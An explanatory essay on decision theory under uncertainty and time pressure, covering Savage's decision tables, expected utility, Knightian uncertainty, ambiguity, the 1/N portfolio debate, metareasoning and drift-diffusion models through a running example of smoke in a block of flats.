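# Deciding under fear, time pressure and uncertainty, and what formal decision problems leave out

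## What a formal decision problem contains

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, or ought to choose, when the result of an action depends on facts they do not fully know. Most of the economists, philosophers, psychologists and statisticians who use it start from a formal decision problem, which describes a choice as a fixed set of options, states of the world, outcomes and (usually) probabilities. Picking between two lottery tickets is close to this. But in a burning building or a failing aircraft, the options may be unclear, the odds unknown and the time short, and the person choosing is often afraid. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied how people act in such conditions, and much of the argument over their findings is about whether it is fair to judge people by the formal problem. There is now a similar argument about AI agents, meaning AI models that act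 over many steps with tools, because many tests of them are structured like formal decision problems.

### The decision table

Most of the field uses the layout from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). An option, or "act", is something the chooser can do or refrain from doing. A state of the world is a description of everything relevant outside the chooser's control. An outcome, or "consequence", is what happens to the chooser if they take a particular option in a particular state.

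Savage illustrates a decision problem with an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three options and two states (the egg is good or rotten) make six outcomes, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs ruined. Using the saucer avoids any risk of ruining the five good eggs but leaves a saucer to wash.

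The states must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so that exactly one of them is true. Bradley's *Decision Problems* explains that Savage's version of the theory also requires that the option and the state together determine the outcome, and that the choice not change how probable the states are. Buying fire insurance can violate the second of these requirements, since an owner with a generous policy may be less careful with matches.

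A person on the fourth floor of a block of flats smells smoke and can either leave by the stairs or wait in the flat with the door shut. The fire is either on the stairs or elsewhere in the building. The figures below are invented, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome in the table to 100 for the best.

| | Fire on the stairs (probability 0.2) | No fire on the stairs (probability 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
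| Leave by the stairs | 0 | 100 |
| Wait | 80 | 60 |

Leaving is worth 0 if it means walking into the fire and 100 if it means getting straight out. Waiting is worth 80 if the fire is on the stairs, where firefighters will find it first, and 60 if it is burning unseen in another flat.

### Expected utility

The numbers in the cells are utilities, measures of how much the chooser prefers one outcome to another. The standard theory tells the chooser to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For an option A and states S₁ to Sₙ:

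EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + p(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)

Here p(S₁) is the probability of the first state and u(A, S₁) is the utility of A's outcome in that state. Leaving scores 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 100 = 80 and waiting scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64, so the person should leave.

That advice holds whenever the probability p that the fire is on the stairs is below one third, not only when it is 0.2. Leaving scores 100(1 − p) and waiting scores 80p + 60(1 − p), or 60 + 20p, and the two are equal when p is one third. So the person needs only enough information to tell whether p is above or below one third.

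The order of the utilities alone does not settle the choice, because the spacing between them also matters. Suppose waiting were worth 95 and 90 instead of 80 and 60. The four outcomes would rank as before, but waiting would now score 91 and beat leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example, in which two sets of utilities rank the same outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices about taking an umbrella. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every utility in the smoke table and adding 10 would give 170 for leaving and 138 for waiting, so the person would still leave.

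One alternative to multiplying and adding is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which in the smoke example means waiting. The best-known arguments for using expected utility instead are two theorems, both of which start from preferences rather than numbers.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem in 1944. It concerns preferences among lotteries with stated odds. Their axioms require that a person can compare any two lotteries, that the ranking never runs in a circle, that preferences do not jump at tiny changes in the odds, and that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The theorem also gives the utilities a meaning. If getting straight out of a fire is worth 100 and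 walking into it is worth 0, then waiting it out on the stairs is worth 80 when the person finds waiting exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of getting straight out and a 20% chance of walking into the fire.

Savage's theorem starts from preferences among acts and does not supply the odds. Its best-known axiom formalizes what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans were going to win the election, and would also buy it if the Democrats were, should buy it without waiting for the result. The principle does not settle the choice for the person on the fourth floor, because waiting is better in one state and leaving is better in the other. From axioms of this kind, Savage proved that a person with suitably consistent preferences acts as if assigning one definite set of probabilities to the states and maximizing expected utility.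 Observers can then infer the probabilities from the person's choices. For example, someone who accepts the utilities in the smoke table and heads for the stairs is acting as if the chance of fire there is no more than one third.

Neither theorem implies that anyone does the arithmetic, and Savage's does not imply that the probabilities are well founded. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another. A roulette player who feels lucky and bets consistently on that feeling satisfies them. When a person's choices and beliefs agree with one another as the axioms require, they are usually called coherent. Whether breaking an axiom makes a person irrational is disputed.

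### When other people supply the states

A game, in the technical sense, is a decision problem in which the states are other decision-makers' choices. Suppose the stairs are free of fire but narrow, and a neighbour across the landing has also smelled the smoke. If only one of them leaves, that person gets out quickly, which is worth 100. If both leave at once, they block each other, and each gets 40. Waiting is worth 60 whatever the other does. The two states are now "the neighbour leaves" and "the neighbour waits".

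The arithmetic looks the same as before, and leaving is better as long as the probability that the neighbour leaves is below two thirds. But the earlier probability depended on the building, while this one depends on what the neighbour expects the first person to do, and the neighbour is working through the same problem. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing their own choice alone. This game has two obvious equilibria, in which one person leaves and the other waits, but the pair can't tell from the table which of them should go.

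A game is a closed problem because its rules list every move and payoff in advance. Binmore therefore treats games as small worlds almost by definition, using Savage's term for situations simple enough that the chooser can examine every contingency before choosing.

### Risk and uncertainty

The smoke table gives a probability of 0.2, but a person who actually smells smoke has no such figure. The economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between these two situations in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Under risk, the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown, and sometimes the possible states or options are too. Knight's own definition mentions only the probabilities, which he called "not capable of measurement". According to the entry *Frank Hyneman Knight* in the Concise Encyclopedia of Economics,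 the practical difference is that people can insure against a risk, because somebody can work out its probability.

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, uses "uncertainty" for any case in which the chooser does not know what will follow, and notes that other writers distinguish between risk, uncertainty, ignorance and ambiguity. In Knight's terms, the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem is about risk, where the odds are known, as in a casino. Savage's theorem extends to cases like horse races, where nobody can look up the true odds but a consistent bettor still behaves as if there were some. That seems to turn uncertainty back into risk, though Savage himself thought the method workable only in small worlds.

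### What the table takes as given

The smoke table yields an answer in a line of arithmetic because whoever drew it up had already settled several other matters.

The table has two rows, and the theory can only compare the options listed there. Suppose the person could also walk to the stairwell door, feel whether it is hot, and then either leave or go back. If the check is reliable and has no downside, this plan is worth 80 when the fire is on the stairs and 100 when it is not, so it scores 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 100 = 96. That beats both original options, but comparing those two more carefully would not have revealed it. Savage considered a version of this objection, in which a rotten egg in the bowl raises new questions about breakfast. He replied that the table needed more rows, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Such rows turn a chain of choices into a single choice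 of plan, made now, but someone still has to think of the plans.

A formal decision problem also assumes that the probabilities are known. The one-third threshold relaxes this assumption but does not remove it, because a person who has no idea whether the chance of fire on the stairs is 5% or 60% cannot use the threshold.

In a formal decision problem, thinking takes no time. Savage acknowledged this assumption, describing it as "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing". He had noticed that someone might not bother to think carefully when the prize is a penny, and he considered treating calculation as an act that itself takes effort. He suspected that any formal attempt would lead to an infinite regress, presumably because the chooser would then have to decide how long to spend deciding how long to think. His ideal chooser also knows everything that follows logically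 from what he or she believes, including the ten-thousandth digit of pi.

A formal decision problem treats the chooser as the same person in every state. Under one of Savage's axioms, learning which state is true cannot reverse a preference between two outcomes. Ordinary life seems full of counterexamples. Someone who prefers a bathing suit to a tennis racket, for instance, will change their mind on hearing that the picnic is nowhere near water. Savage answered that the real outcomes are not the suit and the racket but experiences such as a swim with friends, or sitting on a hot beach holding a racket. Bradley doubts that redescribing outcomes this way is practical in serious cases. Money may be worth more to a sick person than to a healthy one, or less, and a full enough description would have to cover family support, public services and state of mind. If danger also affects how well a person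 can compare outcomes, no redescription of the outcomes would solve that problem.

Finally, the consequences in a formal problem are hypothetical. Someone who picks the wrong row of the smoke table comes to no harm. Savage noted that staging real choices takes time and money and raises moral and even legal questions. In one early gambling experiment, the investigators secretly made sure that every participant would come out ahead. It is cheaper to ask people what they would do. Savage considered this a compromise between economy and rigour for predicting behaviour, but exactly right for his main purpose, which was to let people check their own decisions for consistency.

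### Why theorists leave so much out

These omissions are deliberate and have considerable benefits. The most obvious is that someone can prove an answer is right. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, give the example of a manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible. The manufacturer can use geometry to find the best shape and safely say that no other can uses less tin. The designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot make a comparable claim, because the conditions it will operate in are too complex and uncertain.

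A table also shows where people disagree. If two people on the fourth floor accept the same options and utilities but still disagree about leaving, they must disagree about the chance of fire on the stairs, and they can look for evidence about that. The table also separates the quality of a choice from luck. On the stated odds, one in five people who leave will meet the fire, despite having chosen as well as the other four.

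How much harm an omission does depends on what the decision table is used for. Thoma distinguishes several uses of decision theory, including guiding a choice, judging it afterwards and predicting it, and points out that a theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide to making them if people do better with simpler rules. Assuming that thinking takes no time does little harm when an analyst reviews the fire a month later, but it may be the most important assumption for the person in the flat.

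A chooser who tried to list every feature of the world, Bradley observes, would run out of time and energy before deciding anything. A useful table includes only what affects the choice. Whether to take an umbrella, for example, depends on the chance of rain and not on the chance of a dust storm on Mars. But the chooser has to make that selection before applying the theory. Binmore adds that the habit of reasoning from axioms "closes the mind to factors that are not written into the formalism", and compares the result to applying Euclid's geometry to the whole surface of the earth. The angles of a triangle on a small patch of ground add up to 180 degrees as near as anyone can measure, but those of a triangle the size of an ocean do not. Bradley defends expected utility wherever the chooser can fill in the table, but writes that where the chooser cannot, the theory is "not false but inapplicable".

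## When the odds, the states or the options are unknown

Savage thought that people could fill in a complete decision table for only a small part of life. Taken to its limit, his theory describes someone who makes a single decision about how to live. They would have to compare every possible plan for the rest of their life, covering every contingency in detail, and choose one now. Savage summed up this ideal in the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." He called following the first proverb to this extreme "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human powers, even for a picnic or a game of chess.

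Savage still took the first proverb as his guide, but only for problems that someone has already made small enough. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) uses the two proverbs to define a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before leaping, and a large world as one in which a person cannot cross some bridges before coming to them. In his later paper, Binmore cites Savage as saying that it would be "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage used that word for "Look before you leap" carried to extremes, but his theory rests on that principle, so Binmore's reading is natural.

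Savage admitted that he could not state rules for cutting a problem down to a small world, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience. In his example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The small world treats these three outcomes as certain, but how good each one is for Jones depends on uncertain events that the small world leaves out. The convertible is worth having only if he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, an illness in the family would make him regret buying either car, and high inflation would make him glad he had bought one.

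A small world can also satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still give misleading probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the chance of an economic slump is 0.2, and $100 would be worth 2 units to them in a slump and 1 unit otherwise. A bet that pays $100 in a slump is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units on average. A $100 prize in a lottery unconnected with the economy is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units on average, so this person would find the bet as good as a one-third chance of winning that prize. An observer who saw only the bets would conclude that they put the chance of a slump at one third. Savage's remedy was to require that the small world's probabilities match those from a model of the world that leaves nothing out. Drechsler (2012) points out in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* that nobody has such a model, so nobody can check whether they match.

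### Why consistency needs a small world

Binmore asks why anyone should care about the consistency that Savage's axioms require. Physicists, for example, know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but still use both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. On Binmore's reading, Savage valued consistency because checking for it can improve gut feelings.

The person starts with snap judgments about how likely something is now and how likely it would seem after each possible piece of news. On the fourth floor, the person might put the chance of fire on the stairs at 0.2, but expect to lower it to 0.1 after hearing neighbours walk down and to 0.15 after hearing nothing. These three judgments are inconsistent, because the present probability has to be an average of the ones the news could lead to, and 0.2 is higher than both. So the person changes the judgment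 they trust least and checks again. Savage did this himself when he learned that his answers to a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent.

At the end of this process, the person can derive all their judgments from a single set of starting probabilities, called a prior, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In Binmore's account the prior comes last, whereas textbooks usually start with it, and Bayes' rule only saves the person from remembering all the other judgments. A prior reached this way deserves some trust because it draws on everything the person could learn by imagining how each piece of news would affect them.

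People still have to imagine each piece of news in advance. Ten yes-or-no clues, such as whether the door is hot or an alarm is ringing, can combine in 1,024 ways, and there may be other clues that nobody thought to list. In a large world, people can't think every case through, so they sensibly concentrate on the likelier ones. If something they neglected happens, Binmore argues, they would be foolish not to think again, and they may then change their minds in ways that Bayes' rule forbids. For example, under Bayes' rule, learning only that a fire is in one of two places should not change which is likelier. But someone who had never thought hard about either place may reasonably change their mind about which is likelier.

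Binmore considers Bayesian decision theory, the usual name for Savage's approach, arguably as good a tool as any other available. But he rejects the claim that it is the only rational way to decide in every situation.

### What can be missing from the table

Drechsler distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit into a small world. Under ambiguity, people can list the states but cannot settle on one probability for each. The best-known example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and there are four possible bets.

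| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer red to black in the first pair of bets, and black or yellow to red or yellow in the second. No probabilities can explain both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, since both of its bets win on yellow. Making both choices violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because the pairs differ only in what they pay on yellow, and the two bets within each pair pay the same on yellow.

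Ellsberg collected these answers by informal questioning, and he was most interested in people, including Savage, who stood by their answers after thinking about the conflict with the axioms. Many experiments have since found the same pattern, but its strength varies. Binmore reports that he, Stewart and Voorhoeve found very little aversion to ambiguity in their own version of the test (*How Much Ambiguity Aversion*). He thinks the result depends mostly on whether people suspect the experimenter of rigging the draw. Some of what looks like a dislike of unknown odds may therefore be distrust of the experimenter.

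People may also be unsure what an option will lead to, even when they know the state. For example, the person on the fourth floor may not know whether a shut door will keep the smoke out. Savage handled this by adding states. A cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet can use four states instead of two, by combining whether the egg is rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelet. Drechsler objects that this only moves the uncertainty from the outcomes to the states, because the cook now needs probabilities for the finer states and may have no evidence about them. The cook could instead describe the outcome more loosely, as "an omelet with a rotten egg in it", but would then not know how much to value it.

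Finally, the list of states may be incomplete. Drechsler's example is the tsunami and nuclear meltdown in Japan. Most people left a meltdown out of their plans, though they knew one could happen and would have given it some probability if they had thought of it. The smoke table may have a similar gap. Waiting has a value of 60 in the table whenever the stairs are clear, but it could be disastrous if the fire is climbing the outside of the building.

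Drechsler does not treat missing options as a separate problem. In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state. A full list of states and consequences therefore determines every possible act, although in practice someone still has to think of each one.

Often more than one of these things (the odds, the states or the options) is unknown, and hindsight may not reveal them. The economist John Kay, in *Ergodicity*, compares President Obama's decision to send commandos to Osama bin Laden's compound with President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Obama's raid succeeded, but he may have been lucky and Carter unlucky.

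### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose the person on the fourth floor can say only that the chance of fire on the stairs is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. That range includes the one-third threshold, so the table no longer shows which option is better. As the chance of fire rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected utility of leaving falls from 90 to 50, while that of waiting rises from 62 to 70.

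In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases. The chooser calculates each option's expected utility at the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest result. The worst figure is 50 for leaving and 62 for waiting, so the chooser waits. The rule also fits how people usually answer Ellsberg's question. They choose red, which has 30 winning balls for certain, over black, which might have none, and they choose black or yellow, which has 60 for certain, over red or yellow, which might have only 30.

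One weakness of the rule is that it depends so much on the ends of the range. If the person could lower the top from 0.5 to 0.35, leaving would be worth at least 65 and the rule would favor it, even though the range would still include probabilities at which waiting is better. Drechsler notes that critics also find the rule too conservative. One alternative, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst figures. If the best figure gets weight α, leaving scores 50 + 40α and waiting scores 62 + 8α, so leaving is better whenever α is above 0.375. In *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016), Binmore argues that only equal weights are rational under Hurwicz's criterion. With equal weights, leaving scores 70 and waiting scores 66. People who agree about the fire and every utility can therefore still disagree about what to do if they weight the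 worst case differently.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians answer that special rules are unnecessary because a person can always assign a single probability. Someone who finds every value from 0.1 to 0.5 equally plausible can use the average, 0.3, and leave. For anything they have not thought of, they can add a catch-all state called "something else". This approach always produces a decision. It also protects against a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A bettor can end up accepting such a set if their bets do not fit any one set of probabilities.

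It is difficult to choose a probability without evidence. The traditional advice is to treat all the states as equally likely, but the result then depends on how the person lists them, even though they know the same amount about the fire whichever list they use. If the fire is either on the stairs or elsewhere, the chance that it is on the stairs is one half, and waiting scores higher than leaving, by 70 to 50. If it is on the stairs, in another flat, in the basement or on the roof, the chance is one quarter, and leaving scores higher, by 75 to 65.

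Statisticians often avoid this problem by using a prior that has worked well in similar cases, and Binmore does not object. But such a prior works only while the cases stay similar. Kay's example is mortgage lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders' belief that past records could predict defaults led them to lend to people unlike the borrowers in those records.

The Dutch book argument also has a weakness, because it assumes that a person must take one side of every bet. Kay thinks sensible people often refuse, because whoever is offering the bet may know more than they do. He quotes the advice in *Guys and Dolls* about a stranger who bets that the jack of spades will jump out of a sealed deck and squirt cider in your ear, which is that anyone who accepts will get an ear full of cider. The person on the fourth floor can't refuse, though, because doing nothing amounts to waiting.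 They have to act as if the probability were above or below one third, however little they know.

A catch-all state is harmless when the person has good reason to think it unlikely and one option is already well ahead. Suppose the person gives "something else" a probability of 0.1, fire on the stairs 0.2, and fire elsewhere 0.7. They cannot say what leaving or waiting would be worth in a state they have not described, so each could be worth anything from 0 to 100. Leaving then scores between 70 and 80, and waiting between 58 and 68, so leaving is better whatever the undescribed state turns out to be. If "something else" has a probability of 0.2 and fire elsewhere 0.6, leaving scores between 60 and 80, and waiting between 52 and 72. These ranges overlap, so the table no longer shows which option is better. In a large world, it is hard to establish that the catch-all state is unlikely.

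### Equal shares and optimized portfolios

If probabilities are uncertain enough, calculating the best choice from estimates could be worse than using a crude rule that ignores them. Investment is a convenient place to test this because long records of returns exist. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out the best way to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average return and how much it varies. To use his method, the investor must estimate each asset's average return and variance, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, that is 350 estimates. The crude rule, called 1/N, puts an equal share of the money into each of the N assets.

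DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimizing models on seven datasets. The models included Markowitz's original method and later versions that try to limit the harm from bad estimates. They judged each method on returns it had not used for its estimates, measuring its return relative to its risk, the guaranteed return an investor would consider equally good, and the amount of trading it required. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N.

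An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), illustrates why with two assets that each have a true average return of 8% a year, the same volatility, and a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's method recommends putting 635% of the money into it and betting 535% against the second. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data, but using figures typical of the US stock market, the researchers calculated that Markowitz's method would need more than 3,000 months to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 with 50.

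The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer popularized the 6,000-month figure, telling readers that the complex method would need about five hundred years of data. Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the underlying research is less clear-cut than this account suggests. DeMiguel and colleagues used 1/N as a benchmark and say explicitly that they are not recommending it. They expect optimization to outperform 1/N when there are few assets, a long record, and a large true difference between the best portfolio and an equal split.

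Other researchers have since challenged the result. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute it largely to the study's design, which they say focused on portfolios that were especially vulnerable to bad estimates and heavy trading. Their simpler optimizing methods, which involve little trading, beat 1/N even after high transaction costs. *Mitigating estimation risk in asset allocation* also argues for a middle course, in which investors use each asset's volatility but ignore how the assets move together. Li, in *Sample Selection Bias and 1/N*, identifies 13 rules whose supporters say they beat 1/N, and argues for comparing them across many datasets because a small number of datasets might favour one side by chance.

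The original study shows that the best method for known odds can lose its advantage when people have to estimate the odds. But some methods that use a little of the evidence did better than 1/N, so the study does not show that ignoring evidence is generally wise. It also tests only ambiguity, since the investors had a complete list of assets and a long record for each. The person on the fourth floor has much less information.

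### Stated odds and experienced odds

People outside laboratories usually learn about risks from experience, which can lead them to choose differently than if they had read the odds. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave some students written descriptions of gambles. Other students saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and the students could press as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

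In one problem, people chose between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. Only 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled its outcomes. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of 32, the difference reversed, and 48% of the readers gambled but only 20% of the samplers. In both problems, the rare outcome (getting nothing in the first, winning 32 in the second) seemed to influence people more when they read the odds than when they sampled.

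The simplest explanation is that the samplers often never saw the rare outcome. They typically pressed about 15 times, or roughly seven per button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the 32.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. They confirmed that the gap exists and found that its size depends on the kind of problem, including whether one option is safe. Small samples were the largest cause but not the only one, because the gap remained even when people had seen outcomes in almost exactly the right proportions.

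The same arithmetic applies to smoke. If one smell of smoke in twenty comes from a dangerous fire, about 60% of people who have smelled smoke ten times will never have met a dangerous one. Their experience is evidence, but it would be nearly the same if only one smell in a thousand came from a dangerous fire. The students could keep drawing from two fixed gambles without losing anything, but a resident has no safe way to sample more fires.

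## When thinking uses up the time to act

The person on the fourth floor uses up time with every look around, and the fire may be growing. Deliberation is itself an act that takes time, and the smoke table leaves that time out.

### What a check is worth

Leaving at once is worth 80 points, and feeling the stairwell door first is worth 96 if the check is reliable and takes no time, so learning where the fire is adds 16 points. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts 5 points, whatever the person does afterwards. The check is then worth making only if it takes less than 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 minutes. A one-minute check leaves the person with 91 points, while a four-minute check leaves 76, which is less than the 80 for leaving at once.

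An unreliable check is worth much less time. If feeling the door gives the right answer nine times in ten, it adds 11.2 points and is worth a little over two minutes. At seven times in ten, it adds 1.6 points and is worth about 19 seconds. If it is right less than two times in three, it is worth no time at all, because the chance of fire on the stairs would be under one third even if the door were hot, and the person would go out either way.

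The simplest assumption is that each minute of delay loses 5 points, but the loss may also come all at once. If smoke makes the stairs impassable after two minutes, someone who spends three minutes on the check can then only wait, which is worth 64 even before subtracting anything for the delay. The person usually has no idea when the stairs will become impassable, so they are uncertain about how much they will lose by thinking as well as about the fire.

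### When to stop thinking

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this arithmetic into a general rule in 1991. As *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) explains it, each possible step of thinking has a value:

value of a step = expected gain in utility from taking it − cost of taking it

The chooser takes the step with the highest value, and stops thinking and acts when no step has a value above zero. Feeling the door for one minute has a value of 16 − 5 = 11, so the person should do it. After that they know where the fire is, and nothing else in the table could change their choice, so they should act.

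The rule is harder to apply when steps depend on one another. Suppose the person can listen for neighbours on the stairs and look for smoke under the door, and each clue is right 65% of the time. Neither clue alone could change the decision, so neither has any value by itself. But if both suggest fire on the stairs, the chance of fire there rises to 46% and the person should wait. Using both clues adds 2.8 points on average, which is worth about 34 seconds. Someone who values each step as if it were the last would check neither. This shortcut, known as the meta-greedy policy, is common because the alternative is to compare whole sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows very quickly.

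A more basic difficulty is that applying the rule also takes time. To find out that the door was worth checking, the person had to think of the check, guess how reliable it was and do a calculation. If that took a minute, they lost 5 points, and working out whether the thinking was worth those points would take another calculation. Savage suspected that any attempt to account for the effort of thinking would lead to this kind of regress. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) sets out the regress formally. Finding the best policy takes too much computation, so the chooser subtracts from each policy's utility a penalty for the effort of evaluating it, and looks for the policy with the best net result. But that search is another full optimization problem that takes effort of its own, and subtracting a penalty for that effort creates a third problem. The paper concludes that reasoning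 about reasoning can describe some things well, such as how people divide up their resources beforehand, but cannot by itself define what it is to choose well with limited means.

One way to end the regress of reasoning about how long to reason is to give up on finding the best stopping point. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls the regress "Hamlet's problem" and describes a chooser who builds arguments for and against each act until time runs out or one argument establishes that it is time to act. The regress ends because the chooser may reason about when to stop but does not have to. However, this does not guarantee that the chooser stops at a good moment.

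Another way out is to judge the method of deciding rather than each decision. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares this to a change in moral philosophy, from judging single acts by their results to judging general rules. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed that a rational chooser should maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. The paper objects that working out the ideal amount of deliberation for a single decision may itself take an extreme amount of computation, and that a chooser who looks only at that decision could hardly justify settling for less than the ideal. A designer who compares whole programs can justify it, because a crude program that decides quickly may do better over many decisions than a careful one that decides late.

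The designer still has to do a lot of thinking, but does it before the emergency. *Learning to select computations* (2017) tries this on a small problem in which a program has to predict, for example, whether a stock will rise or fall. The program can buy one piece of unreliable evidence at a time, and it gains a point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong one. The researchers train it in advance on when to stop buying, so that it does not have to work this out from scratch each time. Fire instructions on the back of a hotel door work in a similar way, since somebody decided beforehand what guests should do. The instructions may not help if the actual fire differs from the one their writer imagined.

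### Speed and accuracy

The drift-diffusion model is a standard way for psychologists to describe how people trade accuracy for speed. It covers choices between two answers, such as whether the fire is on the stairs or elsewhere. The chooser keeps a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero. On average the tally moves towards the right answer at a rate v, but noise of size s pushes it up and down along the way. When the tally reaches a boundary, at +a for one answer or −a for the other, the chooser stops and gives that answer. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) gives formulas for the results:

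accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function, and tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Stronger evidence makes decisions both more accurate and faster. With a and s equal to 1, doubling v from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88% to 98% and cuts the mean time from 0.76 to 0.48. The chooser usually cannot make the evidence stronger but can change the boundary. Lowering it saves time, but noise then determines more of the answers.

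The table shows this with v and s both equal to 1. The last two columns give the number of right answers per unit of time for someone who answers one question after another.

| Boundary a | Accuracy | Mean time | Right answers per unit of time, with a gap of 1 between questions | Right answers per unit of time, with a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.153 |
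| 2 | 98% | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.142 |

Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points but cuts the time by more than two thirds. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) explains that the rate of right answers usually peaks at some intermediate boundary, which depends on the gap between questions. When the gap is short, a chooser with a boundary of 1 gets no more right answers per unit of time than one who guesses instantly. When the gap is long, each question takes a lot of time anyway, so it is worth taking more care over the answer.

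A fire is a single event rather than one of a series, but deducting points for time has a similar effect. Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. If 10 points are deducted for each unit of time, the three boundaries in the table score an average of 71, 80 and 79, so the middle one is best. If the deduction is 50 points, they average 62, 50 and 2. The lowest boundary is then best, even though it gives a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

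These formulas assume that both answers seem equally likely at the start and that the evidence arrives at a steady rate. In the smoke table the chance of fire on the stairs is only 0.2, so the tally should start nearer to "elsewhere". The model also works only if the two answers are known in advance, so it can't help someone who has to think of a third.

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) proves that, in this model, whether slower decisions are more accurate depends on what ends the deliberation. If an experimenter cuts people off at set times, those given more time are more accurate. If people stop when their tally of evidence reaches a fixed boundary, quick and slow answers are equally accurate. If they lower the boundary as time passes, slow answers are less accurate. Lowering it can be sensible, since a long wait without an answer suggests that the evidence is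 weak and that more waiting will add little. Experimenters therefore have to impose a deadline to learn its effect, because comparing quick deciders with slow ones does not reveal it.

### What people change under a deadline

When time is short, people can work faster, look at less, or switch to a different way of choosing. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, began with a computer simulation to test which of these should help. They broke ten strategies into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two values, and limited how many steps each strategy could take. They scored each strategy from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always finding the best option.

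The most thorough strategy rates every option on every feature, weights the ratings by each feature's importance and adds them up. With unlimited steps, its accuracy score is 1 by definition. With only 50 steps, its score fell as low as 0.2, because it evaluates one option completely before starting on the next and often ran out of steps before reaching the good ones. Another strategy, elimination by aspects, drops every option that falls short on the most important feature, then moves on to the next feature. Its score fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. Someone using it to choose among several ways out of a building might first rule out any with smoke in them, then any that are very long. Under the tightest limit, this quick check of every option was the most accurate strategy in three of the four kinds of problem the researchers simulated.

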